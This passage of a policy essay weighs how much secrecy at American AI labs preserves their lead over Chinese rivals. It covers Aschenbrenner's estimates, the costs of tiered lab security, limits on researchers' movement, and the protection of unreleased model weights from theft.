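Events since 2024 suggest that Aschenbrenner's estimate was too high. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default if they could keep their secrets, and thought Chinese labs would run short of training data without the next big breakthrough. OpenAI's o1 was probably the kind of breakthrough he had in mind, since he named reinforcement learning as a candidate. DeepSeek matched o1 in 130 days, using a method DeepSeek had published before o1 came out. Either someone leaked the secret, which nobody has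 shown, or it was easier to work out than he thought.

His estimate also covers much more than people who change employers. He worried about hackers, gossip at parties, screens readable through office windows, and engineers whom a Chinese lab might hire for $100 million. Applying the middle values of s, c and r to his 10 to 20 months gives half a month to one month for controls on researchers, close to the middle case.

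#### Secrecy slows research too

Aschenbrenner argues that American labs would be better off with 90 percent of their speed and all of their secrets than with full speed and no secrets. Over two years, a 10 percent slowdown would set them back 2.4 months. That is worthwhile if secrecy protects a lead of ten months, but not if it protects a lead of 0.85 months. His argument assumes that everything leaks at once without strict security, but the rival's present lag of several months suggests otherwise.

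Stricter secrecy disrupts a lab's work more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The first two are ordinary good practice and cause little trouble. At the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, staff begin to notice the restrictions. The top two are meant to stop the spy agencies of leading states, and would change how a lab works by requiring isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers may travel and whom they may talk to. RAND's researchers say that a leak could save a rival years of work, but they decline to estimate the effect of stealing any particular insight.

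At the highest levels of security, protecting secrets includes restricting researchers' movement. Aschenbrenner's list of what such security would take includes "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that security of this kind would severely harm recruitment, retention and research speed. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that closing every route for spies could take years and deprive a country of the foreign talent its best companies depend on.

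The middle levels look more promising. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a lab need to know exactly how a given breakthrough works, even if many more know the general idea. Keeping the details to those people protects against hacking, careless conversations and resignations, while a visa rule does nothing about the first two. If such measures covered 40 percent of the inflow instead of 20, the middle case would double to 1.7 months. Aschenbrenner notes that trading firms keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could give away a whole strategy. Many of those firms are in New York or Chicago, though, and can pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, whereas labs in California can't force departing staff to stay out.

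Protecting finished models from theft could matter more than controls on researchers. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney cite estimates that China is seven to ten months behind and argue that the American lead depends on keeping unreleased models secure. If someone stole such a model's weights for China, China would catch up completely until a better model was built. Preventing one such theft could therefore save as much time as the high case for controls on researchers. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights for China, so better protection may not have saved any time so far.
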